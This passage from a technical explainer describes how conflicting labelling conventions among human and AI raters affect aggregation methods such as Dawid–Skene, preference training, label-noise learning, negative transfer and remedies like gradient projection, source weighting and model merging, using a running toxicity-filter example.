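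The company's data strongly contradict this. Each of the two B raters appears to mislabel 100 of the 700 harmless messages. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong on about 14 messages, and exactly one would be wrong on about 171. In fact, they mislabel the same 100. This comparison shows that carelessness alone doesn't explain the errors, but it isn't part of fitting the model, so someone has to run it separately.

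Walter and Irwig discuss a study in which three experienced readers examined chest X-rays of 1,692 men who worked in asbestos mines and mills, looking for thickening of the lining around the lungs. The model estimated that one reader missed 36% of true cases, against 24% and 25% for the other two, and also raised more false alarms. Walter and Irwig suggest that this reader may have been less accurate, may have used different diagnostic criteria, or may only have looked worse because the other two made the same mistakes as each other. With three readers, fitting the model uses all the information in the data, leaving none to test whether the readers' errors are independent. A fourth reader makes such a test possible, although the test may miss real dependence.

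Some newer methods drop the assumption that raters vote independently. Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models*, add terms for how strongly each pair of raters tends to vote together, so that redundant votes count for less. They also prove that in some cases a method that assumes independence keeps getting a fixed share of labels wrong however many raters are added, even though every rater does better than chance.

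Allowing for dependence between raters would rightly make the result for the quoted insults less certain, but it wouldn't determine which rule to use. Raters in the same pool always give the same answer, so the five raters supply only two distinct sets of labels. Walter and Irwig count three independent quantities in two raters' labels, too few to estimate the basic model's five unknowns.

The problem is at least as serious with AI raters, which often learn from similar data. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine language models from seven families judge whether one sentence follows from another on 1,000 items from ChaosNLI. Measured against the majority of the 100 human labels, the average correlation between two models' errors was 0.391. A standard formula converts this into an equivalent number of independent votes:

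$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{9}{1 + 8 \times 0.391} \approx 2.2$$

The models' majority vote matched the human majority on 72% of items. Kohli estimates that independent raters with the same individual error rates would have matched it on about 94%. Dawid–Skene and accuracy-weighted voting closed at most 11% of such gaps across four datasets.

Some of these shared "errors" may not be mistakes, because people often disagree about these items too. On 51 items, all nine models gave a different answer from the human majority, and "contradiction" was heavily overrepresented among their answers. The models may share a broader idea of what counts as a contradiction, which would make them more like pool B than like nine careless raters.

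### Reliability scores in preference training

The same approach is now in use for training chatbots. Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, introduced Reliability-Guided Preference Optimization (RGPO), which applies Dawid–Skene to comparisons between two answers:

1. Each rater prefers one answer, prefers the other or declares a tie. The EM algorithm estimates a three-by-three confusion matrix for each rater and the probability of each possible true preference for each pair.
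2. A rater's reliability score is the average of the three entries on the matrix's diagonal, which give the chance of a correct answer for each kind of pair.
3. The most probable preference becomes the training label. Pairs that are most probably ties are dropped.
4. Each remaining pair gets a weight that depends on how far the raters agree, with reliable raters counting for more and tie votes left out.

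For the last step, let $H$ be the entropy in bits of the weighted vote, which is 0 when everyone agrees and 1 for an even split. The weight is

$$\tilde{s} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(\tanh(1-H) + 1\big)$$

at the default setting. A unanimous pair gets 0.88. A three-to-two split among equally reliable raters still gets 0.51, so it pulls the model towards the winning side with more than half the force of a unanimous pair.

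Huang and colleagues added RGPO to three training methods, including direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on preferred and rejected answers without a separate reward model. They trained two small open models on the MultiPref and HelpSteer2 datasets and measured how often the models' answers beat those of an older GPT-4 model on two benchmarks. RGPO improved 32 of the 36 results and slightly worsened the other four. For Llama-3-8B trained with DPO on MultiPref, it raised the win rate from 43.7% to 46.6% on Arena-Hard, and from 35.6% to 38.3% on AlpacaEval 2 after a correction for answer length. The largest gains came with SimPO, a variant of DPO that had done very badly on HelpSteer2 without RGPO.

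It's less clear that the gains come from knowing which raters are reliable. HelpSteer2 doesn't identify its raters, so Huang and colleagues used each judgment's position in the list as a stand-in for the rater's identity, and RGPO still helped. RGPO also classified many more pairs as ties: 29% of MultiPref, compared with 12% when all raters counted equally. Part of the improvement may come from training on fewer disputed pairs. Huang and colleagues also tried removing judgments that raters had marked as unsure. This helped less, but it removed only 4% of judgments. A fairer comparison would drop as many disputed pairs as RGPO does.

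A rater who regularly departs from Huang and colleagues' "true preference" gets a lower score, although they describe it as a statistical summary that isn't meant to impose one objectively correct answer. *RE-PO* (2025), a similar method, had the same effect on MultiPref. Even when it initially assumed that raters were 95% or 99% reliable, it gave lower scores to those whose choices consistently conflicted with the preferences the model was learning, and the paper describes these raters as noisy. But Zhang and colleagues traced many of MultiPref's disagreements to matters such as length and format, so a rater could get a low score for consistently preferring shorter answers.

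Huang and colleagues list as a limitation that they tested only models of up to 8 billion parameters. They write that larger models may cope better with noise, but that this would not remove "systematic conflicts" between raters' preferences.

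## What one model learns from contradictory labels

A company can skip aggregation and train on labels as they arrive, which is cheaper because each message needs only one rater. Suppose it sends each of 10,000 messages to one of the five raters at random. About 1,000 of the messages quote an insult, and the raters mark about 600 of those harmless and 400 harmful.

### The average of the raters' rules

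Most classifiers and language models learn by minimising cross-entropy. The model gives each possible label a probability, and its loss on an example is minus the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the label in the data. Confident mistakes therefore produce large losses, since the loss is 0.69 if the model gave the observed label a probability of 0.5, but 4.6 if it gave 0.01.

Suppose the model can recognise a quoted insult but can't tell who labelled it. It has to give all such messages the same probability $q$ of being harmful. Since 40% of their labels are "harmful", the average loss is

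$$L(q) = -0.4 \ln q - 0.6 \ln (1-q)$$

The derivative is zero when $0.4/q = 0.6/(1-q)$, which gives $q = 0.4$ and a loss of 0.67. A model that followed A's rule, with $q = 0.01$, would have a loss of 1.85.

The calculation works for any number of feedback sources. Let $w_k(x)$ be the share of labels on inputs like $x$ that come from source $k$, and let $f_k(y \mid x)$ be the probability that source $k$ gives label $y$. The labels then follow the mixture

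$$p(y \mid x) = \sum_k w_k(x)\, f_k(y \mid x)$$

and a model that predicts $q(y \mid x)$ has an average loss on $x$ of

$$-\sum_y p(y \mid x) \ln q(y \mid x) = H(p) + \mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q)$$

The entropy $H(p)$ depends only on how mixed the labels are. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, $\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q)$, is zero when $q = p$ and positive otherwise. With enough data and a flexible enough model, the model's predictions therefore converge to the average of the sources' rules, weighted by how often each source labels that kind of input. For a quoted insult, the probability of "harmful" is 0 under A's rule and 1 under B's, so the average is 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 1 = 0.4. The model would give the same 0.4 to a message that every rater found ambiguous and called harmful 40% of the time.

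### From probabilities to answers

A classifier usually reports its most likely label. That makes every quoted insult "harmless", so the filter follows A's rule, just as it would after a majority vote. But the company might cautiously hide any message with a probability of harm above 0.3. The filter would then apply B's rule to all the quoted insults, even though the company only meant to change how it treats uncertain cases.

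Language models usually sample their answers in proportion to their probabilities. Such a model would call 40% of quoted insults harmful and could give opposite verdicts on the same message if asked twice. It would be wrong on 40% of these messages by A's rule and on 60% by B's.

Text that a language model generates from a random start can reflect its training mixture quite closely. In *Measuring Fingerprints of Web-filtered Text Datasets and Fingerprint Propagation Through Training*, Mansour and Heckel (2024) had two models with public training mixtures each write 2,048 passages, starting from a single random token. A separate classifier then assigned each passage to the source it most resembled, such as books, code or Wikipedia. For most sources, the share of passages was close to the source's true share of the training mixture.

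Developers can control the randomness with a setting called temperature, $\tau$. The usual formula raises each probability to the power $1/\tau$ and rescales the results to add up to 1:

$$q_\tau(y \mid x) = \frac{q(y \mid x)^{1/\tau}}{\sum_{y'} q(y' \mid x)^{1/\tau}}$$

At a temperature of 1, the model labels 40% of quoted insults harmful. The figure falls to 31% at 0.5 and to under 2% at 0.1. Lowering the temperature gradually replaces the mixture with the majority's rule.

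### When the input gives the source away

So far the model has had no information about who labelled a message. Suppose a third of the messages are forum posts and the rest are private chats, and that pool B labels 80% of the forum posts and 20% of the chats. B still supplies 40% of all labels, but forum posts look different from chats, perhaps because they are longer or open with a greeting to the group. A model that learns to distinguish the two can lower its loss on quoted insults from 0.67 to 0.50 by giving those insults a probability of 0.8 in forum posts and 0.2 in chats.

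| How the model answers | Quoted insult on the forum | Quoted insult in a chat | Agreement with the labels on quoted insults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most likely label, no cue | harmless | harmless | 60% |
| Random choice, no cue | harmful 40% of the time | harmful 40% of the time | 52% |
| Most likely label, with cue | harmful | harmless | 80% |

The filter now applies B's rule on the forum and A's rule in chats. Nobody chose this policy, but it would look like an improvement on a standard test. If the company labelled its test messages the same way, accuracy over all messages would rise from 96% to 98%.

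Models can recognise individual raters when the raters wrote the text. Geva, Goldberg and Berant (2019), in *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?*, trained BERT, an early language model, to identify the five most productive writers in each of three datasets. On CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions, it scored between 0.76 and 0.91 for each writer on F1, a measure of accuracy with a maximum of 1. On MNLI, a much larger dataset with many more writers, it scored below 0.5. Recognising writers can inflate test results. On the third dataset, OpenBookQA, accuracy was 12 to 23 points lower on questions by writers the model had never seen than on a random split.

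Raters who only mark existing messages don't leave traces of this kind. The cue must come from how messages are assigned to them, for example if each pool handles messages from a different platform, language or month.

Pooled datasets are a common source of cues because each has usually been collected and cleaned differently. Mansour and Heckel trained a classifier on passages from three web datasets, C4, RefinedWeb and FineWeb, which draw on the same web archive and use similar filters. The classifier identified the right dataset 74.8% of the time, compared with 33.3% for guessing. On just C4 and FineWeb, a classifier reached about 87% accuracy and two machine learning researchers reached 63%. Removing line breaks, lists and other formatting lowered the classifier's accuracy to 72%, so formatting was only part of the cue.

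The cue may have nothing to do with the content. In *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias*, Liu and He (2024) trained a network to identify which of three image collections a picture came from, and it reached 84.7% accuracy. In *What Are We Really Measuring?*, Saleknia and Sabokrou (2026) trace much of this ability to the images' original resolution, which leaves faint marks even after resizing to the same dimensions. When they grouped images by content instead, the groups matched the collections little better than chance.

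A company can check whether messages reveal the rater pool by training a classifier to predict the pool from the message alone. In the forum example, always guessing pool A would be right 60% of the time, and guessing from the platform would be right 80% of the time. Some developers give the model the rater's identity on purpose, which lets them choose whose rule it applies.

### Why independent errors cancel and a shared rule does not

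Suppose raters mislabel a share $e$ of items and their errors fall evenly on $m$ wrong answers. The correct answer gets a share $1-e$ of the labels and each wrong answer gets $e/m$, so the correct answer is the most common one as long as

$$e < \frac{m}{m+1}$$

If errors are spread evenly across the nine wrong digits, the correct digit remains the most common label until 90% of the labels are wrong. If every error follows the same false rule, the errors for each digit all fall on one wrong answer, and the limit drops to 50%.

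Rolnick, Veit and colleagues came close to the 90% limit with pictures of handwritten digits in *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise* (2017). For every correctly labelled picture, they added 100 with random labels. The correct digit then had about 11% of the labels and each wrong digit about 10%, yet the trained network correctly identified 91% of new digits. In another test, they used 20 unreliable labels for each correct one and made some wrong digits more common than others. The network's accuracy stayed high until the most common wrong digit was nearly as frequent as the correct one.

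When there are only two labels, all errors on a message give the same wrong answer, so whether the most likely label is correct depends on how the errors are spread over the messages. If raters mislabel 10% of messages at random, about 90% of the labels on every kind of message are correct, and so is the most likely label. Measured against A's rule, pool B's "errors" make up only 4% of all labels, but they are all on quoted insults, where they make up 40%. If B supplied slightly more than half of the labels on quoted insults, the most likely label there would follow B's rule.

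When errors cancel, a model can outperform the people it learned from. *Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu et al., 2024) proved that this can't happen at a temperature of 1 if every expert is equally likely to label each input, because the model then reproduces the experts' average, which can't be better than the best expert. At a low temperature, the model in effect takes a majority vote, which can beat every individual expert if they make different mistakes.

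Zhang, Zhu and colleagues tested this by training language models on records of online chess games. One model was trained only on games by players rated up to 1000, and another on games by players rated up to 1300. At a temperature of 0.001, both played at a rating of around 1500. They outperformed the players in their training data only at low temperatures, and most of the benefit came from a small number of positions where the choice of move mattered a lot. A third model, trained on games by players rated up to 1500, did not outperform those players. The researchers suggest that its training games were too uniform, and they found that players in that dataset varied less in their choice of moves. A player rated 1000 may resemble a 1500 player who makes random blunders, while players rated 1500 may share the same weaknesses.

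Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) state in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* that a low temperature removes errors only if the errors are uncorrelated. They simulated 100 experts who each knew a random 20% of a set of invented facts and had random false beliefs about the rest. A model trained on the experts' writing answered more than 80% of questions correctly at a temperature of 0, but only about 20% at a temperature of 1.

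If experts share misconceptions, Abreu and colleagues argue, a model can still outperform them when each expert writes mostly about what they know. In terms of the mixture, $w_k(x)$ is then largest for the sources that are right about $x$. For two experts $a$ and $b$, whose average scores on input $x$ are $r_a(x)$ and $r_b(x)$, they prove that the model can beat both only if

$$\mathbb{E}_x\big[(r_a(x) - r_b(x))\,(w_a(x) - w_b(x))\big] > 0$$

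The benefit depends on the better expert on a topic supplying more of the data about it. The same mechanism operates in the forum example, but without the benefit. Pool B has more weight on the forum because of how the company divided the work, which has no bearing on whether B's rule suits a forum.

### Random errors against one false rule

Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, trained small language models from scratch on 5,000 maths problems, each appearing once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. In one version of the data, the wrong solutions contained random errors, while in the other they followed a consistent false rule for each type of problem, such as expanding $a(b+c)$ to $ab + c$.

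His main measure is the share of probability that a model gives to the correct solution, out of the total for that solution and every wrong one that the error generator could have produced:

$$\text{share} = \frac{P(\text{correct})}{P(\text{correct}) + \sum_i P(\text{wrong}_i)}$$

A model that reproduced the training frequencies would score 50% in both versions. The study also measured pair accuracy, which is how often the model assigns a higher probability to the correct solution than to one particular wrong solution.

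| Model size (parameters) | Correct share, random errors | Correct share, one false rule | Pair accuracy, random errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 million | 18.6% | 43.5% | 71.7% |
| 12 million | 31.6% | 45.8% | 84.1% |
| 26 million | 44.1% | 46.4% | 89.2% |
| 86 million | 59.0% | 48.8% | 87.4% |

At the largest size, the correct solutions had a nine-point advantage over random errors and none over the false rule. A second set of problems gave almost the same result, 59.4% with random errors and 50.1% with the false rule. Small models spread some probability over solutions they have never seen, so their low shares don't mean that they preferred wrong answers. In a related test, even a 3.5-million-parameter model trained without any errors scored only 64%. The false-rule figures are slightly below 50% mainly because the wrong solutions were a little shorter, which makes them more probable.

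Pair accuracy makes the model look much better because it compares the correct solution with only one wrong solution at a time. Suppose a model gives the correct solution a probability of 50% and each of ten wrong solutions 5%. The correct solution wins every comparison, even though the model is just as likely to produce a wrong solution as the correct one. Krestnikov showed this effect by increasing the number of false rules per problem type in the smallest model's training data. Pair accuracy rose from 47% with one false rule to 79% with two and 90% with ten, while the correct share was 48% with one or two and 39% with ten.

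An earlier version of the paper treated the rise in pair accuracy as evidence that models favour whichever set of answers is easier to compress. Krestnikov has withdrawn that argument, so the nine-point advantage over random errors, which the mixture formula doesn't predict, has no established explanation. Predictability seems to matter. In models of 418 million to 3 billion parameters, the correct share was about 53–57% when the wrong answer was unpredictable and 43–45% when a digit in the problem determined it. Part of that drop may come from the models' lower confidence in the correct answer. One of the single false rules was an exception, because it altered only the first multiplication in a problem and left the correct share at 56% in the 86-million-parameter model.

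Pool B's rule resembles the consistent false rule, since anyone who knows B's rule can predict B's label from the message. In Krestnikov's experiments, the models' preference between two such rules depended largely on how frequent each was. The models preferred the false solution in 72% of pairs when the false rule supplied 60% of the solutions, and in 90% of pairs when it supplied 80%.

### Networks that memorise every label

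The mixture formula assumes that the model treats similar messages alike. A large network can instead memorise the label of each training message, even if the labels are random. *Understanding and Utilizing Deep Neural Networks Trained with Noisy Labels* (2019) argues that such a network's predictions on new items have the same distribution as the noisy labels.

In *Distributional Generalization*, Nakkiran and Bansal (2020) took photographs labelled "animal" or "object", changed the label of 30% of the cats to "object", and trained a network until it fitted every training label. The network then labelled about 30% of new cats "object", while its labels for other animals hardly changed, even though the training data did not identify which animals were cats. A model that had learned the probabilities and reported the most likely label would have labelled every cat "animal".

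A network trained this way on the company's data would label about 40% of new quoted insults harmful, even if it always output its most likely label. It would probably behave much like a program that copies the label of the most similar training message. Each message would get the same label every time, but that label would depend on whether an A or a B rater had labelled the similar training message. The conflict would not show up in the network's accuracy on the training data, which would be perfect.

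Memorisation does less damage in some tasks. In *Reason to Rote*, Du, Mondorf and colleagues (2025) trained a small language model on 40,000 additions of four-digit numbers, 5% of them with wrong answers. The model at first gave the correct sums even for the examples with wrong answers, and later memorised the wrong answers. It still added new numbers almost perfectly. For memorised examples, the team could often read the correct leading digit from the model's middle layers, before the last layer replaced it with the wrong one.

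Liu and Lu (2026), in *Unveiling Memorization–Generalization Coexistence*, found that networks can learn a correct rule from much noisier labels even when their answers don't show it. They trained two-layer networks on modular addition, in which numbers wrap around as hours do on a clock, with 80% of the training labels wrong. The networks answered new problems poorly. But they had encoded the correct rule as regular waves in their weights, and accuracy became nearly perfect when the researchers kept only the strongest wave in each neuron. Unlike Du and colleagues, Liu and Lu found that the networks learned wrong labels slightly faster than correct ones early in training, so which labels a network learns first seems to depend on the set-up.

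In both arithmetic studies, the wrong answers were scattered randomly over many possibilities, so the model had no single wrong answer to give on new problems. The relabelled cats all had the same wrong label, which probably explains why the error spread to new cats. Labels from two conventions are more like the cat labels. Recovering a hidden rule wouldn't settle the conflict either, because a network trained on both pools could contain two rules, each correct for the raters who follow it.

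### The ceiling on measured accuracy

Contradictory labels also limit how well a model can score on a test. If the company gives each test message to one random rater, even the best possible classifier that can't tell who the rater is will match only 60% of the labels on quoted insults and 96% of all labels.

*Label Convergence* (Tschirschwitz and Rodehorst, 2024) estimated a ceiling on scores for object detection, where a model draws a box around each object in a picture and names it. The researchers used 5,000 images from the LVIS dataset that two people had annotated separately. In one image, one annotator's box for a cupboard included the drawer and the other's did not. The researchers treated one person's boxes as predictions and the other's as the correct answers, then calculated mean average precision (mAP), the usual score for detection models, on a scale from 0 to 100. They estimated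 that the ceiling was between 62.6 and 67.5. The best model at the time scored 66.8, and they concluded that contradictory labels were limiting results on LVIS more than the models were. On a set of chest X-rays, the ceiling was 44 to 50 and the best model scored 31, so better models could still raise the score considerably.

However, agreement between two annotators isn't a strict upper limit. Tschirschwitz and Rodehorst point out that a model could exceed it by learning the convention of a group that supplies most of the labels. They did not measure this, but the quoted insults can serve as an example. Let $p_y$ be the share of raters who give label $y$. Two randomly chosen raters agree with probability $\sum_y p_y^2$, while a model that always gives the most common label agrees with a random rater with probability $\max_y p_y$, which is never lower. With a 60–40 split, two raters agree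 on 52% of quoted insults, and the model agrees with a rater on 60%. With an 80–20 split, these rates rise to 68% and 80%. When raters disagree, only an even split makes the two rates equal, which is why the researchers recommend that annotators contribute roughly equal amounts.

Cues to the source can raise the score further, as in the forum example, where the model matched 80% of the labels on quoted insults. A score above the ceiling may therefore mean only that a model has learned whose labels to expect. The doubly annotated LVIS images don't identify the annotators, so researchers can't use them to check whether one person's or one group's convention dominates.

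## When adding a differently labelled source makes a model worse

Suppose the company decides that its filter should follow pool A's rule, so that people can quote an insult to report it. It has some messages labelled by pool A, and another firm offers a larger collection labelled by pool B. The two rules agree on 90% of messages, so the filter could learn a lot from the extra labels, but those labels are wrong for the company's purpose on every quoted insult.

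Researchers call the data that a model has to do well on the target, and any additional data a source. Negative transfer is a drop in performance on the target caused by training on a source. Wang, Dai and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing and Avoiding Negative Transfer*, define it by comparing two runs of the same training method $M$, one with the source data $S$ and one without:

$$R_T\big(M(S,T)\big) > R_T\big(M(\emptyset,T)\big)$$

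Here $T$ is the target data and $R_T$ is the expected error on new target items. The negative transfer gap is the left side minus the right side, so a positive gap means the source made the model worse.

To test whether a source makes a model worse, we have to compare the same method with and without the source. If we compared the best possible method with the source to the best possible method without it, we would never find harm, because a method can ignore the source. Comparing an ordinary method with the source to the best possible method without it would make a poor method appear to show negative transfer even if it never used the source.

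### How many target labels the company already has

Whether B's labels help depends on how much the filter can learn without them. Suppose a filter trained on $n$ consistently labelled messages mislabels a fraction $3/\sqrt{n}$ of new ones. (This curve is invented, but error does usually fall more slowly as data grows.) Suppose also that the filter labels every quoted insult harmful once most of the labels on quoted insults come from B.

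| A's labels | B's labels added | Error by A's rule without B | Error by A's rule with B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 9,600 | 15% | 12.7% |
| 10,000 | 15,000 | 3% | 11.7% |
| 10,000 | 5,000 | 3% | about 2.4% |

With only 400 labels of its own, the company gains from adding B's data because the filter gets much better at ordinary messages. But the filter now blocks every report of abuse, which the total error in the first row doesn't show. With 10,000 labels of its own, adding 5,000 of B's does no harm, since A's labels still outnumber B's on quoted insults, but adding 15,000 nearly quadruples the error.

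Wang and colleagues found the same dependence on target data with photographs of 31 kinds of office object. The target was pictures from a digital SLR camera and the source was product pictures from Amazon. The team distorted a random 70% of the source pictures and gave random labels to an independently chosen 70%. With no labelled target pictures, adding the source raised accuracy by 17.2 points. It lowered accuracy by 1.2 points when 10% of the target training pictures had labels, by 8.9 points at 30% and by 18.8 points at 50%.

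The altered labels in this experiment were random, so a source that consistently followed one false rule could probably harm the model as much with fewer wrong labels.

### Different inputs, different rules and small models

*A Survey on Negative Transfer* (Zhang, Deng and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes between sources whose inputs differ from the target's and sources that label the same inputs differently. A model that is too small can also get worse when trained on a source that would not harm a larger one.

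A filter trained mostly on forum posts may do badly on private chats because the inputs differ. But if A raters label both, the right label for any given message is the same in both collections. A small model may have to give up some accuracy on chats to fit the posts, but with enough chats and a large enough model, the harm goes away.

More data or a larger model won't remove a conflict between rules, because the model still converges to the mix of labels it receives. The company would have to change that mix or give the model the source of each label. In Chinese word segmentation, where datasets split the same sentences into words differently, adding a tag that names the dataset can make a second dataset improve the model instead of making it worse.

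A bound by Ben-David and colleagues, which the survey quotes, separates these effects. For a classifier $h$,

$$\epsilon_T(h) \le \epsilon_S(h) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,d(X_S, X_T) + \lambda$$

where $\epsilon_T$ and $\epsilon_S$ are its errors on the target and the source, and $d$ measures how differently the inputs are distributed. The constant $\lambda$ is the lowest total of the two errors that any single classifier of the chosen type can reach. If both pools label the same kinds of messages, $d$ is zero. Any classifier must contradict one of the pools on each quoted insult, so $\lambda$ is 0.1. A filter that learns B's rule perfectly has no source error, and the bound allows it a target error of up to 10%, which is exactly what it makes. More of B's data can lower $\epsilon_S$ but not $\lambda$.

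Another experiment by Wang and colleagues fits this account. They used two very similar sets of photographs, with labels on 30% of the target training pictures. Adding the source still improved accuracy by 6.5 points when they distorted every source picture but left the labels alone. It lowered accuracy by 8.2 points when they distorted 90% of the source pictures and randomised 90% of the source labels.

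In practice, data and models are limited, and differences between inputs can do a lot of harm. In *ForkMerge*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2023) trained networks on DomainNet, a collection of images in six styles, including photographs, paintings and quick drawings. The styles share the same 345 categories, so their labels do not conflict. When the team trained on pairs of styles with equal weight, accuracy on the target style was lower than with the target alone in 23 of the 30 source-target combinations. Training on all six styles together reduced accuracy on quick drawings from 73.0% to 50.8%.

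In *Beyond Simply Environment Scaling*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained AI agents on the same interactive tasks with the situation either described in text or shown in pictures. A single agent trained on the whole mixture of tasks scored 1.3% lower than separately trained agents in the text version and 10.7% lower in the picture version.

### How two sources pull on the same weights

A model learns by adjusting its weights in small steps. The gradient of a loss is the direction in which that loss rises fastest, so training moves the weights the opposite way. With two sources, the step combines both gradients:

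$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta - \eta\,(g_A + c\,g_B)$$

where $\theta$ stands for the weights, $\eta$ is the step size and $c$ is the importance given to source B. The cosine of the angle between the gradients measures how well they agree:

$$\cos\varphi = \frac{g_A \cdot g_B}{\|g_A\|\,\|g_B\|}$$

The cosine between the gradients of A's and B's losses, $g_A$ and $g_B$, is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposed. If B's loss has weight $c$ and the learning rate $\eta$ is small, a gradient step changes A's loss by about $-\eta(\|g_A\|^2 + c\,g_A \cdot g_B)$. If the cosine is negative, A's loss falls more slowly than it would without B, or rises if B's gradient is large enough.

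This can happen even in a filter with two weights. The first weight adds to a message's score if the message contains an insult, and the second adds to it if the insult is quoted. The logistic function turns the score into a probability of "harmful". Both weights start at zero, so every probability starts at 0.5. Each pool supplies one abusive message, with features (1, 0), and one quoted insult, with features (1, 1). The gradient for each message is (predicted probability − label) × features.

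1. Pool A labels the abusive message 1 and the quoted insult 0. The gradients are (−0.5, 0) and (0.5, 0.5), which average (0, 0.25).
2. Pool B labels both messages 1. The gradients are (−0.5, 0) and (−0.5, −0.5), which average (−0.5, −0.25).
3. The cosine between the two averages is −0.0625 / (0.25 × 0.559) ≈ −0.45.
4. The sum is (−0.5, 0), so a joint step of size 1 moves the weights to (0.5, 0).

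This step lowers the loss on B's labels from 0.693 to 0.474 but raises the loss on A's labels to 0.724. A step on A's labels alone would have lowered that loss to 0.635.

However, a negative cosine does not prove negative transfer, because the cosine concerns the next step on the training loss and negative transfer concerns error on new items. Jiang and colleagues found that the two were not strongly correlated. In one of their examples, the gradient of weight decay, a standard penalty on large weights, can oppose the task's gradient, yet weight decay often improves accuracy on new items because it reduces memorisation of the training data.

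### Projecting the gradients

PCGrad, a method from 2020, removes the part of each gradient that opposes the other. When the cosine is negative, it replaces A's gradient with

$$g_A' = g_A - \frac{g_A \cdot g_B}{\|g_B\|^2}\, g_B$$

and treats B's gradient the same way. In the example, the new gradients are (−0.1, 0.2) and (−0.5, 0), and the step moves the weights to (0.6, −0.2). Both losses now fall, to 0.675 for A and 0.475 for B.

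The improvement doesn't last. Once the filter recognises plain abuse, only the quoted insult still produces a gradient, and the two pools' gradients for it point in exactly opposite directions. PCGrad then reduces both to zero, so the filter's predicted probability for quoted insults stops changing. Its final value depends on the path training took rather than on which rule the company wants.

PCGrad also barely improved accuracy on DomainNet, where the labels agree. Jiang and colleagues report an average accuracy of 63.3% with PCGrad, 63.0% with plain joint training and 69.8% with separate training for each style. PCGrad is also resource-intensive, because it needs a separate gradient for every source at every step. In *Decentralized Instruction Tuning*, Choi and Kim (2026) calculate that storing the gradients of a 3-billion-parameter model for 136 datasets would take about 816 gigabytes.

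### Weighting the source

Another remedy gives each source example a weight that reflects how useful it is for the target. Wang and colleagues train a second network to tell target examples from source examples, given both the input and the label. Its output provides an estimate of the ratio

$$\omega(x,y) = \frac{P_T(x,y)}{P_S(x,y)}$$

which becomes the example's weight. If the two pools label the same mix of messages, the ideal weight is 1 for every B example on which the pools agree. It is 0 for a quoted insult marked harmful, because A never gives that label. The company would keep 90% of B's data and lose nothing but the conflict. In the office-object experiment with 30% of target labels, weighting raised accuracy from 70.2% to 81.3%, slightly above the 79.1% that the method reached without the source.

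*High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* (Driss, Frick and colleagues, 2026) applies weighting to reward models. The method trains a reward model on weighted comparisons, measures its loss on a small target set, and calculates how that loss would change if each comparison's weight had been slightly higher or lower. It then adjusts the weights and repeats the process.

Most of the training data came from Arena, a website where users compare chatbots' answers. The team had 155,577 human comparisons, labels from Gemini 3 Flash for the same pairs of answers, and another 10,000 comparisons that Arena had flagged as coming from bots or adversarial users. Gemini agreed with the human label on 68% of pairs, but nobody checked how much of the disagreement reflects a different convention and how much is error on either side.

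One target consisted of comparisons in science, mathematics and coding, labelled by qualified raters or by checking mathematical correctness. These comparisons differ from Arena's data in topic and labelling procedure. An unweighted reward model trained on the human comparisons had a test loss of 0.6631, barely better than the 0.693 it would get by giving every answer a 50% chance of being preferred. Weighting reduced the loss to 0.5572.

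That test favours weighting because only the weighted model had access to the 6,796 target comparisons. In a fairer test, Driss and colleagues gave each approach the same number of target comparisons. Using 250 to set the weights and adding the rest to the training data worked better than adding them all.

Mixing bot data into human data made the unweighted model worse, especially when the share of bots was high. Weighting the data corrected this in almost all cases, but it can overfit the target set. In some runs, further adjusting the weights lowered the loss on the target set while raising it on test data.

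### Training apart and merging

A third approach trains separate copies of a model and then averages their weights. ForkMerge does this repeatedly:

1. Copy the model. Train one copy on the target alone and the other on the target and the source together.
2. After a fixed number of steps, try different weighted averages of the two copies and keep the one that does best on held-out target data.
3. Start both copies again from that average.

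If the source only does harm, ForkMerge's search gives the jointly trained copy no weight. On DomainNet, ForkMerge avoided negative transfer in all 30 combinations of source and target. When each style was the target and the other five were the source, its accuracy averaged 71.1%, compared with 69.8% for training on each style alone. Training on all the styles and then fine-tuning on the target takes less compute and achieved much of that gain, reaching 70.4%.

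Choi and Kim's method, MERIT, is for instruction tuning, in which a model learns to follow requests from many datasets at once. MERIT computes an average gradient for each dataset from up to 200 examples and compares these gradients by cosine similarity. It then uses principal component analysis to find the main directions in which the gradients differ, and splits the datasets into two, four or eight groups along those directions. It trains a separate copy of the model on each group and averages the copies once at the end.

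A 3-billion-parameter model trained jointly on 136 image-and-text tasks averaged 54.3 on eight benchmarks. With MERIT's eight groups it averaged 57.0, and with eight random groups 54.5, so the choice of groups mattered. The choice hardly mattered in a text-only experiment, where MERIT's groups scored 58.4 and random groups scored 58.3.

The datasets in these mixtures mostly had different tasks, rather than different labels for the same items. But they conflicted over how long an answer should be, which is closer to a difference of convention. Many of the tasks call for very short answers, and after joint training the model gave them to open-ended questions too. When asked about the significance of a film scene, it replied "love". Its score on LLaVA-Wild, a benchmark of open-ended questions, fell from 53.2 before training to 41.9, while with MERIT it was 52.0. LLaVA-Wild and a benchmark on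 reading text in images account for about four-fifths of MERIT's total gain over joint training.

Averaging the weights of models trained on separate pools does not resolve a direct contradiction between the pools' labels. Suppose the two-weight filter learns (4, −8) from pool A and (4, 0) from pool B. The first pair of weights gives a quoted insult a 2% probability of being harmful, and the second gives it 98%. Their average, (4, −4), gives it 50%, the same as joint training on equal numbers of labels from each pool.

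How copies of a model are trained affects how much performance they lose when merged. Ren, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Enough Is as Good as a Feast*, trained copies of a language model on five tasks, including mathematics, coding and logic puzzles, and merged them in pairs. Depending on the merging method, copies trained to imitate example answers (supervised fine-tuning) lost an average of 18–22% of their performance, while copies trained by reinforcement learning lost 7–17%.

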